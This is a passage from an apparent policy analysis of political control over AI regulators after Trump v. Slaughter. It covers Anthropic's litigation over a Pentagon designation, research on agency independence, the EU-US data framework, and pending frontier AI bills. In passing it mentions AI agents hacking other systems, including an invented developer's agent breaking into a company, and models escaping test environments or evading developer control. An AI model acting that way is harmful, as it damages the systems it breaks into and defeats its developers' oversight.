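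On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Katsas wrote that heated rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful.

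The judges disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The one before Lin requires a risk that "an adversary" will tamper with a system, while the one before Katsas refers to "any person", as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. But the wording cannot explain their disagreement about the First Amendment, which was over what had provoked the Pentagon. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for arguing in public, whereas Katsas thought they were responding to its refusal to sign.

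Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI did not cause the designation. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, which weakens the inference Lin drew from the timing. Lin's ruling is more persuasive about the broader measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a company that makes tank parts should be forbidden to use Claude for its accounting.

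The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Even if it rehears the case, the full court might not settle the question of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation, and she did not decide the speech claim.

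### A developer's case against the FTC

Katsas and Lin agreed that a developer's advocacy on AI policy is protected speech. A developer's wealth also shouldn't defeat its claim. On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the FCC from continuing an early review of the licenses of eight Disney-owned ABC stations. The FCC had ordered the review the day after Trump attacked a sketch by the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel. According to Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr's War On ABC* (2026), the agency argued that a company with Disney's money could not be intimidated. AliKhan answered that any broadcaster, "wealthy or not", would think twice when its business was at stake.

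AliKhan also treated Trump's words as evidence of the agency's motive, writing that the FCC's chairman had taken them "as his marching orders". *Slaughter* may help targets of FTC investigations link the president's words to the agency's motive. Roberts held that FTC commissioners exercise only the president's power, which makes it harder for the government to argue that the president's hostility is unrelated to their actions. The target would still need evidence that this hostility influenced the decision.

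OpenAI and Anthropic would have more trouble with causation than Disney did. Given the hacks, the FTC could plausibly say that it would have investigated any developer with the same record. Lin herself distinguished a 2026 appeals decision in which hostile talking points did not invalidate an executive order that had a legitimate basis. The Supreme Court also requires people who sue over a retaliatory prosecution to show that the charges lacked probable cause. If judges applied a similar rule to FTC investigations, the hacks alone might defeat the claim.

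Anthropic would therefore probably lose a retaliation suit on the evidence now public. Its case is slightly stronger because Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's justification for the designation, now leads the Super Intelligence Force with Ferguson. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But Anthropic would have to show that Michael's hostility influenced the FTC, and no public evidence shows this.

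A developer might do better by challenging particular requests. The FTC needs sandbox logs to understand a hack, but it would struggle to explain why it also needed a chief executive's letters to senators about AI regulation.

All the targets that succeeded in court had opponents who were unusually open about their hostility. Officials who disliked a developer but kept quiet about it would leave a judge much less evidence. Even a full search of their messages might reveal nothing if the president never stated his wishes.

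### The cost of winning late

| Target | Government's first step | First court order protecting the target | Effects on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Matters | FTC demand, May 20, 2025 | August 15, 2025, after 87 days | It said the demand disrupted its work and its relations with others |
| NewsGuard | FTC demand, May 20, 2025 | None by early December 2026 | It produced 41,000 pages and continued to face restrictions on its customers |
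| Anthropic, in California | Announcements by Trump and Hegseth, February 27, 2026 | March 26, 2026, after 27 days | More than 100 business customers raised concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a federal contract |
| Disney | FCC order, April 28, 2026 | November 25, 2026, after 211 days | ABC began weighing whether the FCC might hold each political booking against it |

A company that wins in court usually cannot recover its losses from the government. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation Anthropic was challenging there while the case continued. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might lose billions in revenue and could never collect damages. But they gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over its AI suppliers during an active military conflict, and described the danger to Anthropic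 as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). A developer might fare better against the FTC, because the agency could not ordinarily invoke a war.

Large developers can afford to wait for a ruling, but smaller targets may not be able to. NewsGuard's lawyers accused the FTC of trying to "burden and bleed" the company through the cost of compliance, and if that was the aim, the agency achieved much of it before any judge ruled.

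### Favors are harder to challenge

Courts can do even less when the FTC protects a company by declining to act against it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally cannot review such a refusal. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to decide where to spend its limited resources, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess it. He added that an agency isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act, so people have less need for a court's protection.

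The reasoning makes sense for an agency that cannot pursue every violation, but it also protects an agency that is doing someone a favor. Suppose a rival of Larkfield, the invented developer whose agent broke into Depot, has an identical accident. The rival's owner is a friend of the president, and the FTC closes its inquiry without explanation. The victims could sue the company, but they probably could not make the FTC reopen its inquiry. A court might dismiss their case against the FTC before it even considered *Chaney*, because the Supreme Court has long held that a private citizen generally has no legal stake in whether the government prosecutes someone else.

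Larkfield could cite the rival's treatment as evidence of selective enforcement, if it ever learned of the closed inquiry. If it won, a judge might dismiss the case against Larkfield, but the inquiry into the rival would stay closed, and both careless developers would escape enforcement.

Under one exception to *Chaney*, courts may step in when Congress has told an agency when it must act, but the FTC Act leaves the commission broad discretion over whether to bring a Section 5 case. Rehnquist also left open the possibility of review when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. A public announcement that the FTC would never act against any AI company might qualify, but quietly dropping a series of cases against the president's friends, and citing a shortage of staff or evidence each time, almost certainly would not.

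## Whether insulation from the president changes how regulators behave

Courts can rarely make the FTC pursue a company, so fair treatment depends mostly on how commissioners behave when nobody can review their choices. Research only partly supports the assumption, common among critics of *Slaughter*, that commissioners behaved more neutrally while they had for-cause protection. Presidents and members of Congress influenced the FTC and similar agencies throughout the decades of protection, but the protection seems to have mattered more as the parties moved apart.

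### Two views of a good regulator

The best-known modern argument for presidential direction of agencies is Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001), which she published as a law professor, nine years before joining the Supreme Court. In it, she described how President Clinton, building on Reagan's practice, turned the work of regulatory agencies into an extension of his own agenda. She thought this made government more accountable, because the public can watch a president more easily than a bureau, and more effective, because one office could coordinate many agencies. Her argument is compatible with her vote in *Slaughter*, because she was writing mainly about ordinary executive departments and accepted that Congress could keep other agencies at a greater distance from the president.

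Supporters of presidential control add, as Roberts did in *Slaughter*, that an agency outside the president's control tends to answer to Congress instead. A voter in Ohio who dislikes how the FTC treats an AI developer can vote against the president or his party, but not against a committee chairman from Texas.

One argument for insulating regulators from the president is that developers can more easily believe a promise from officials whom the president cannot fire for keeping it. Political scientists call such a promise a credible commitment. For example, if the FTC said it would go easier on developers that report accidents promptly, a developer would have to guess whether that promise would survive a quarrel with the White House or the next election. Secure terms may also encourage commissioners to spend years learning a technical subject. Jones, Lindley and Smith (2025), in *Testing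 the Independence Hypothesis*, cite two legal scholars on the benefits of insulation. Matthew Stephenson argues that some separation from politicians makes policy swing less from one administration to the next, and Rachel Barkow argues that careful design can help keep an agency from falling under the influence of the industry it regulates.

The Regulatory Review's *What Humphrey’s Legacy Protects* (2026) focuses more on political donors. If a president can fire a commissioner for refusing a favor to a donor, the public has more reason to doubt the agency's work, even when no donor received a favor. One of the article's examples is the FTC's 2019 settlement, in which Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its handling of users' data. People who thought the amount was too low could at least assume that the commissioners had not approved it to keep their jobs.

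Other scholars doubt that the power to fire matters much. Jones and colleagues cite Ganesh Sitaraman, who argues that presidents may not need this power and that using it can backfire. They also cite Aziz Huq, who considers it clumsier than the other ways of influencing an agency. If Sitaraman and Huq are right, the FTC lost less in 2026 than either side in the Supreme Court supposed.

### Protected agencies still followed presidents

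In 1982 the political scientist Terry Moe found that the behavior of the FTC, the National Labor Relations Board and the SEC varied with the president's administration, which suggests that for-cause protection had not made these commissions neutral.

*Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation* (Moe, 1985) looked more closely at how the labor board balanced the interests of business and unions. Presidents had a significant effect, but so did congressional committees, courts, the board's staff, the groups that dealt with it, and the state of the economy. With so many influences, the effect of any one is hard to isolate. For example, unions that expect a hostile board may bring only their strongest complaints, and could then keep winning the same share of cases even though the board had become tougher on them.

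A president could produce these results without threatening anyone, by naming a chair and filling vacancies. Devins and Lewis, in *Not So Independent Agencies*, began with the FCC, where President George W. Bush made three appointments soon after his 2001 inauguration and policy seemed to change quickly. Their data did not support their suspicion that faster turnover among commissioners was giving presidents control sooner than before, and they put more weight on party polarization. A new president still has to wait for a majority from his own party, but that majority is now more likely to share his views.

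*The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls the political independence of these agencies "a convenient fiction". Its examples include the Obama White House pressing the FCC over net neutrality and the FTC aligning its agenda with President Biden's. These examples are good evidence against the idea that protected commissioners stood above politics. But they mostly involve officials who already agreed with the president, and for-cause protection was meant for those who disagreed, so the examples are much weaker evidence that the power to fire commissioners adds nothing to a president's influence.

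### Congress and the FTC's caseload

The most famous study of political influence on the FTC, Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), concerns Congress. In the 1970s the agency tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children, sued the largest oil and cereal companies, and investigated undertakers and used-car dealers. By 1979 many people in Washington considered it out of control. Senators held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped several of its projects. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* argued that the FTC had been doing what the senators who oversaw it wanted all along, until different senators took over that role.

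Weingast and Moran measured how much senators wanted an active FTC using the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gives legislators for their votes. The scores alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC issues. They then compared the scores of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency with the kinds of cases the FTC brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer credit law, and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on textile labels and on price discrimination that hurts small businesses.

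After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC had many cases and rules already under way and could not change direction as fast as the subcommittee had. On this account, the new subcommittee used the 1979 hearings to reverse its predecessor's policy.

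Weingast and Moran published the academic version of the study in 1983, with a formal model of how a legislature directs an agency, and again reported systematic congressional influence over the FTC's decisions. Timothy Muris, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau and would later chair the agency, challenged them on the extent of that control in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986). Weingast and Moran replied in the same issue of the journal with *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986).

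Moe's more damaging objection was that the study left out President Nixon. Wikisum's *Moe* summarizes his 1987 article, but Wikisum is an archive of graduate students' notes and so a weak source for the details. For years, politicians had used the FTC to hand out jobs and expected little work from it. After a critical report from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Nixon appointed two successive chairs who fired the idle staff and made the agency active. Because liberal senators and reforming chairs were influential at about the same time, Weingast and Moran may have credited Congress with a change the president made. Moe also doubted that Congress could use the budget to control an agency that enforced too little, since a cut would leave it able to enforce even less.

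Another weakness is that the estimates stop in 1976, before the most striking part of the story, the subcommittee's turnover. Weingast and Moran used them to predict how a sudden fall in the subcommittee's scores would change the caseload, which is less convincing than measuring the change. They also studied only the cases the FTC brought, so their data would not include an investigation the agency dropped because a senator asked.

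The dispute over whether the FTC was following the Senate or Nixon's chairs matters less for the question of neutrality. In either case, the agency changed course with elected politicians when no president could lawfully fire a commissioner over policy. The study also weakens the complaint that protected agencies answer to nobody, but it supports the narrower complaint that the FTC may have answered to a few senators whose views differed from those of Congress as a whole.

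### Mergers and the companies back home

Merger reviews allow a cleaner test because companies planning a large merger must notify the government whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Researchers can therefore see the deals that went through easily as well as those the agencies fought. In *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2017) studied US mergers from 1998 to 2010. They checked whether each company had its headquarters in the state or district of a member of the Senate or House judiciary committees, which oversee antitrust enforcement.

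The effects were strongest in the mergers that most threatened competition. When the buyer's representation on the committees was more senior by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), the probability of early approval rose by 12.1% and the review was 5.8 days shorter. When the company being bought had more senior representation, the probability of early approval fell by 8.1% and the review was 3.6 days longer.

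The second result could mean that politicians were protecting local jobs, which mergers often eliminate. To test this, Mehta and colleagues separated friendly mergers from hostile ones, which the target's managers oppose. Targets with powerful representatives got quicker reviews in friendly mergers and slower ones in hostile mergers. In both cases the local company tended to get the outcome it wanted, which is more consistent with politicians helping the company than with politicians protecting its workers.

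Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the committees were the cause. Review outcomes changed when committee members left for reasons that plausibly had nothing to do with the mergers. Representation on other powerful committees, with no authority over antitrust, made no detectable difference. Buyers spent 46% more on lobbying in the year of a merger than in the year before, and companies that lobbied or gave political contributions tended to get better outcomes. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), reaches the same main conclusion.

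The study cannot show whether for-cause protection helped. The FTC and the Justice Department divide merger reviews between them and need not disclose which agency handled a particular deal, so the researchers could not separate the two. Comparing them could have tested whether political connections mattered less at the FTC, whose commissioners had for-cause protection in those years, than at the Justice Department, whose antitrust chief has always served at the president's pleasure. The study also left out mergers that the companies abandoned before the review ended, and some of those companies may have given up because they expected to lose.

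The study shows that protection from the president did not keep politics out of merger reviews, because members of Congress and the companies in their districts could still influence them.

### The board that lost its protection in 2010

Jones and colleagues directly tested the effect of protection from removal, using *Free Enterprise Fund* as a natural experiment. That ruling ended the protection of the board that oversees company auditors but didn't change other agencies' protection. The researchers measured how often the audit board's members left before their terms ended, both before and after the ruling, and compared the change with that at seven agencies that kept their protection. These agencies included the labor board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but not the FTC.

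The data cover 141 terms that 109 officials served between 2002 and 2023. Early departures rose from two before the ruling to seven after it at the audit board, and from seven to fifteen at the other agencies. On average over the whole period after 2010, losing protection raised the estimated risk of an early departure by 35% to 77%, depending on the version of the model. None of these estimates was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them.

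The researchers then divided the years into shorter periods. They found no effect up to May 2018, eight years after the ruling. From June 2018 to March 2023, they estimated that members were about 4.7 times as likely to leave early as they would have been with protection. This result was statistically significant (the model's coefficient was 1.553, and *e*^1.553 ≈ 4.73).

That large number comes from very few people. The audit board and the comparison agencies diverged sharply only after the November 2020 election. Over about two and a half years, all five of the board's members left early, compared with two officials at the other seven agencies combined. The SEC fired one of the five, chair William Duhnke, in 2021. Two Republican SEC commissioners accepted that the SEC had the power to fire him without cause but objected that it had not followed a fair process.

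The researchers also looked for two phases because a graph of the data suggested them, which makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. They concede that their favored explanation, that the effect of protection depends on circumstances, is hard to disprove. The audit board is an unusual case because its members answer to the SEC, not the president. Early departures are also an imperfect sign of political pressure. Of the 24 departing officials whose party the researchers could identify, half left under a president of their own party.

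Their explanation is still plausible. As long as both parties broadly agreed about an agency's job and thought it wrong to purge its leaders, the legal protection made little difference. Once that agreement broke down, the law was the main thing keeping officials in place. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Jones and colleagues noted the irony that the Supreme Court might abolish removal protections just when they had started to matter. They also observed that judges could cite the finding whether they think protected officials obstruct the president or think the protections keep politics out of law enforcement.

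The old agreement has since broken down. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counted 20 officials with for-cause protection whom Trump had fired or tried to fire in just over a year. The firings also show that this protection is limited, because most of the officials lost their posts while their statutes still forbade removing them without cause.

### Why the party limit needed the removal clause

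For much of the twentieth century, a president could comply with the limit on each party's seats without appointing anyone who disagreed with him. Democratic presidents could appoint liberal Republicans, and Republican presidents could appoint conservative Democrats. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) examines whether presidents still do this. The previous study to cover many agencies dated from 1964, when both parties included a wide range of opinion.

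Researchers have concluded that limits on how many commissioners can come from one party now have a real effect, because the parties are more sorted by ideology. A Democratic president today would struggle to find a liberal Republican for the FTC. Polarization therefore makes commissioners from the other party more likely to disagree with the president, even as it makes those from the president's own party more loyal.

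Commissioners from the other party can also influence decisions without winning a vote. MLex's *‘When I was there’* recounts how Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the FTC under Clinton, worked closely with the Republican commissioner Thomas Leary. Both knew antitrust law in detail, and Pitofsky believed that the agency would do better in court and in Congress if it voted 5-0. A chair who wants unanimity has to consider objections from commissioners the majority could outvote. The account comes from former colleagues who remember the period fondly, so it shows that the structure could work this way but not how often it did.

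Selin (2013) treats an agency's independence as the product of many structural features, including protection from removal. Studies of a single feature are therefore hard to interpret. At the FTC, the limit on how many commissioners could belong to one party depended on removal protection to keep minority members in their seats, so a study that counted only early departures would miss the effect of losing every minority member at once.

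Contrary to predictions, the studies found that protected agencies were neither neutral nor beyond the reach of elected politicians. They offer moderate support for a more limited claim, that protection restrains a president who is determined to replace officials he dislikes, particularly when the parties are far apart. The arguments about accountability and credible commitment remain almost untested. The case for accountability requires voters to blame presidents for what regulators do, but none of these studies measured whether they do. The case for credible commitment could be tested by comparing how long companies could rely on a policy with and without protected commissioners, but none of the studies made that comparison.

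Evidence from the years since 2025 may not settle these questions either. Gavil and Kovacic (2025), in *A Defense of the “For Cause” Termination Provisions*, describe the FTC firings as part of a wider campaign to expand presidential control, which also included efforts to shrink the federal government. If the FTC's decisions change, researchers will find it hard to separate the effect of the firings from the effects of everything else that happened at the same time.

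### Europe's test of the FTC's independence

European officials have to judge the FTC's independence because of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It generally forbids companies to send personal data abroad unless the European Commission has found that the destination protects the data adequately, or the companies adopt approved safeguards such as standard contract clauses. When the Commission assesses a country's protections, it must consider whether the country has independent authorities that enforce its data protection rules.

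In July 2023 the European Commission found that the US adequately protects personal data sent to companies in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. A company joins by publicly promising to follow the framework's privacy principles. If it breaks that promise, the FTC can sue it for deception under Section 5, just as it might sue an AI developer that broke a safety promise. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) quotes the European Commission's decision, which calls the FTC "an independent authority" and repeats the three grounds on which a president could remove a commissioner. The framework also covers data from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026).

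The framework's second part deals with surveillance by the US government. Europeans who think American intelligence agencies misused their data can complain to the Data Protection Review Court, which, despite its name, is part of the Justice Department. President Biden created it by executive order. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had struck down two earlier data agreements in cases brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, and Biden issued the order in response to the second ruling.

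Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the new framework in 2023. He focused on surveillance, arguing that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization. On September 3, 2025, the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected his case and upheld the Commission's decision despite the two earlier defeats (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The General Court relied partly on rules that limit the removal of the review court's judges, according to Neal Gerber Eisenberg's *The Impact of Trump v. Slaughter on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*.

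The General Court asked whether protection was adequate when the European Commission adopted its decision in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*. Trump had fired Slaughter and Bedoya before the judgment, but the court had little room to consider this because it was assessing the situation in 2023. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which has been more skeptical of US surveillance than the General Court, according to JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. If the Court of Justice also looks only at the situation in 2023, it could decide his appeal without saying much about *Slaughter*.

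The Supreme Court's ruling directly contradicted the European Commission's description of the FTC. Next's *Le Data Privacy Framework remis en question* reports that Latombe wrote to the Commission's president demanding an immediate end to the framework. Schrems's organization, noyb, sent its own letter and counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. On July 31, 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, sent a letter asking the Commission to examine whether the framework was still valid, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

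noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the review court is vulnerable too, since Trump could change Biden's order at any moment. The IAPP article *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (2026) replies that *Slaughter* leaves the review court's protections in place. The reply is sound as far as the ruling goes, because the justices struck down a limit that Congress had placed on the president, while the review court's protections come from the executive branch itself. But noyb's worry doesn't depend on the ruling, since a president could also have rewritten the order in 2023.

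As of November 19, 2026, the Data Privacy Framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participants, and Latombe's appeal was undecided. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that Schrems was preparing a new challenge based on *Slaughter* but had not filed it. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said the situation was under "ongoing assessment" and the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework for the US Commerce Department, saw no practical effect because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises.

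Greenstein added that few complaints reach the FTC. A person must first complain to the company, and can then use an independent dispute service and binding arbitration. These steps reduce how often the FTC's independence matters, but the cases left for the FTC are the ones they failed to resolve. And if the FTC seldom has to act, its recent record is little evidence that it would act against a company the president favored.

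Both officials also work for governments that want data transfers to continue. Skadden, the law firm that wrote the Mondaq article on the Supreme Court's decision, thinks the Commission is unlikely to repeal its own finding, but that the Court of Justice could also strike down the framework. If that happened, companies could use standard contract clauses or internal corporate rules, which other institutions enforce.

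The European test gives legal guarantees much more weight than the OECD does, so it can fail an agency that has behaved well. Its one sensible justification is that foreigners can read the law on who may fire FTC commissioners but cannot see the cases the FTC decides not to bring.

### From merger reviews to AI

The studies of mergers and consumer cases depend on large numbers of cases. Weingast and Moran could compare the shares of different kinds of cases over thirteen years, and Mehta and colleagues could compare many similar deals. But only a few companies build frontier AI models. If the FTC pursues three of them and leaves a fourth alone, no statistical test can distinguish a political favor from an ordinary difference in the evidence.

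For AI models, researchers also have nothing equivalent to the merger filings, so they would miss any favor that consisted of not opening an investigation.

Ordinary consumer fraud cases are also a poor guide to AI cases because they are less political. Both parties want the FTC to stop people who sell fake cures or worthless franchises, and presidents seldom care about a particular case. Under the theory of Jones and colleagues, protection from removal would make little difference to such work. Trump, by contrast, has made AI a personal priority and put the FTC's chairman on his task force. The loss of protection should therefore affect AI cases more than the agency's average case. This inference is reasonable, but much of the evidence for it comes from five departures at an audit board.

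The findings about Congress probably apply better to AI. The leading developers are rich companies headquartered in a few districts, and they have strong reason to lobby the members who oversee the FTC. Restoring the commissioners' protection would not stop that lobbying. Unlike with most mergers, though, some senators are pressing for tougher enforcement, so congressional pressure could push the agency either way.

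Bednar (2025) argues in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* that a president needs both the power to direct an agency and an agency with experienced people who know the subject and the process of making policy. For AI cases, the FTC would need engineers whether or not the president could fire its commissioners.

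## Ways to limit political control after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress cannot pass a law restoring FTC commissioners' protection from removal, because *Slaughter* held that such protection is unconstitutional. Congress can still order an agency to do specific things by specific dates, require it to explain its actions publicly and get a judge's approval before acting, and assign part of the work to people who don't answer to the president. But most current proposals would give oversight of frontier AI to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will.

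### The bills before Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. In September, Senate negotiators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

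| Proposal | Main sponsors | Overseer | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Trahan (D) and Obernolte (R) | Commerce | The secretary can suspend a model by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Commerce | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) | Commerce | The government can block a dangerous model |
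| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Homeland Security | The department can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Commerce | The government can block an unsafe model |
| Anthropic's draft | None yet | Commerce | A federal judge can suspend a model if Commerce asks |

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

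Commerce is an odd choice for anyone worried about political control. It has no party limit or fixed terms, and its secretary can act without the second vote that Ferguson needed in the IonQ case. A recent controversy over the chip company Nvidia shows the risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce agents spent months investigating an Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and nobody has proved favoritism. But a department with these powers over AI would face the same suspicion whenever it spared a large developer.

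Congress could instead try to protect a lower official from removal. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the commerce secretary appoint a new under secretary for AI security. The Court has not overruled its decisions allowing some protection for officials below the top rank, but in *Seila Law* it described that exception as covering officials with limited duties and no policymaking role, and this under secretary would write rules. A president could also tell the secretary to overrule the under secretary. Another drawback is that the Senate would not vote on the appointment.

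### Duties and deadlines

The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans, on licensing outside evaluators, and on which changes to a model or plan trigger new duties. *Slaughter* does not prevent Congress from setting such requirements. A president may choose who carries out a law, but the Constitution still requires him to make sure they do.

For frontier AI, the most useful duty would be to review individual accidents. Congress could require the agency to examine every reported escape from a test environment, decide within 90 days whether to act, and publish its reasons. Outsiders could then compare how the agency treated Meta's hack with how it treated Anthropic's.

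A law requiring the agency to sue would be riskier. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court quoted its 2023 statement that the executive branch decides "how aggressively to pursue legal actions" against lawbreakers. A president could argue that such a law takes that decision away from him.

He could also let the deadline pass. The FTC missed the 90-day deadline that Trump himself set for its statement on state AI laws. If someone with a legal stake sues, a judge can order a late agency to take a step that the law clearly requires, but the judge usually won't dictate the result. The agency could then publish an empty rule or write "insufficient evidence" on every closed file. Even so, critics could check a bad excuse against the known facts, which they cannot do when an agency says nothing.

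### Logs of White House contacts

Congress could require the overseer to publish, within ten days, the date, participants and company name for every communication with the White House about a named developer. This log would give senators more information than they got from Ferguson, who would not tell them about any conversations with Trump.

Such a law would probably survive *Slaughter*, because the president could still give instructions and fire people who ignore them. He would have a stronger objection that the log violates the confidentiality of his advisers' discussions, but that objection would be weaker if the log omitted what was said.

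The log would be easy to evade. A president can announce what he wants on television or rely on officials who already know it. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he could hear the White House's opinion of a developer at a meeting about something else. It would work best against private requests to help or hurt a particular company, especially if staff could safely report a call that wasn't logged.

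### A judge's approval before blocking a model

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would need approval from a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

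*Slaughter* would not prevent a rule requiring the government to get a judge's approval before acting against an AI developer, since the FTC already has to ask a judge for an injunction. The rule would help a developer that has angered the White House, because the government would need evidence good enough to persuade a judge, whom the president can't fire.

The FRONTIER Act would involve a judge only after the secretary had issued an order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90. A developer could therefore lose a model for 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court, but some of its customers might have left by then.

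Acting before a judge approves makes sense in a real emergency, such as an AI agent spreading through hospital networks. Congress could let the secretary halt a model for three days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

A determined president would look for a different law, such as one on export controls. Anthropic had to halt access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of export controls, and restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act's narrower bar applies only when the government acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could say it was restricting exports for some other reason.

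Court approval also does nothing about favors. If Commerce never asks a judge to stop an ally's model, the judge has nothing to decide.

### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people, and that AI-powered fraud would not count. The criticism is fair, but the House's FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures for deaths and damage. It does list more dangers than Anthropic's bill, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and theft or extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

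Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. One difference is that Anthropic's proposal would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, while the House bill would require them to earn a license.

The most serious dispute concerns state laws. A month before the leak, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups demanded that any federal law include, at a minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Anthropic's draft would not meet the last demand because it would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

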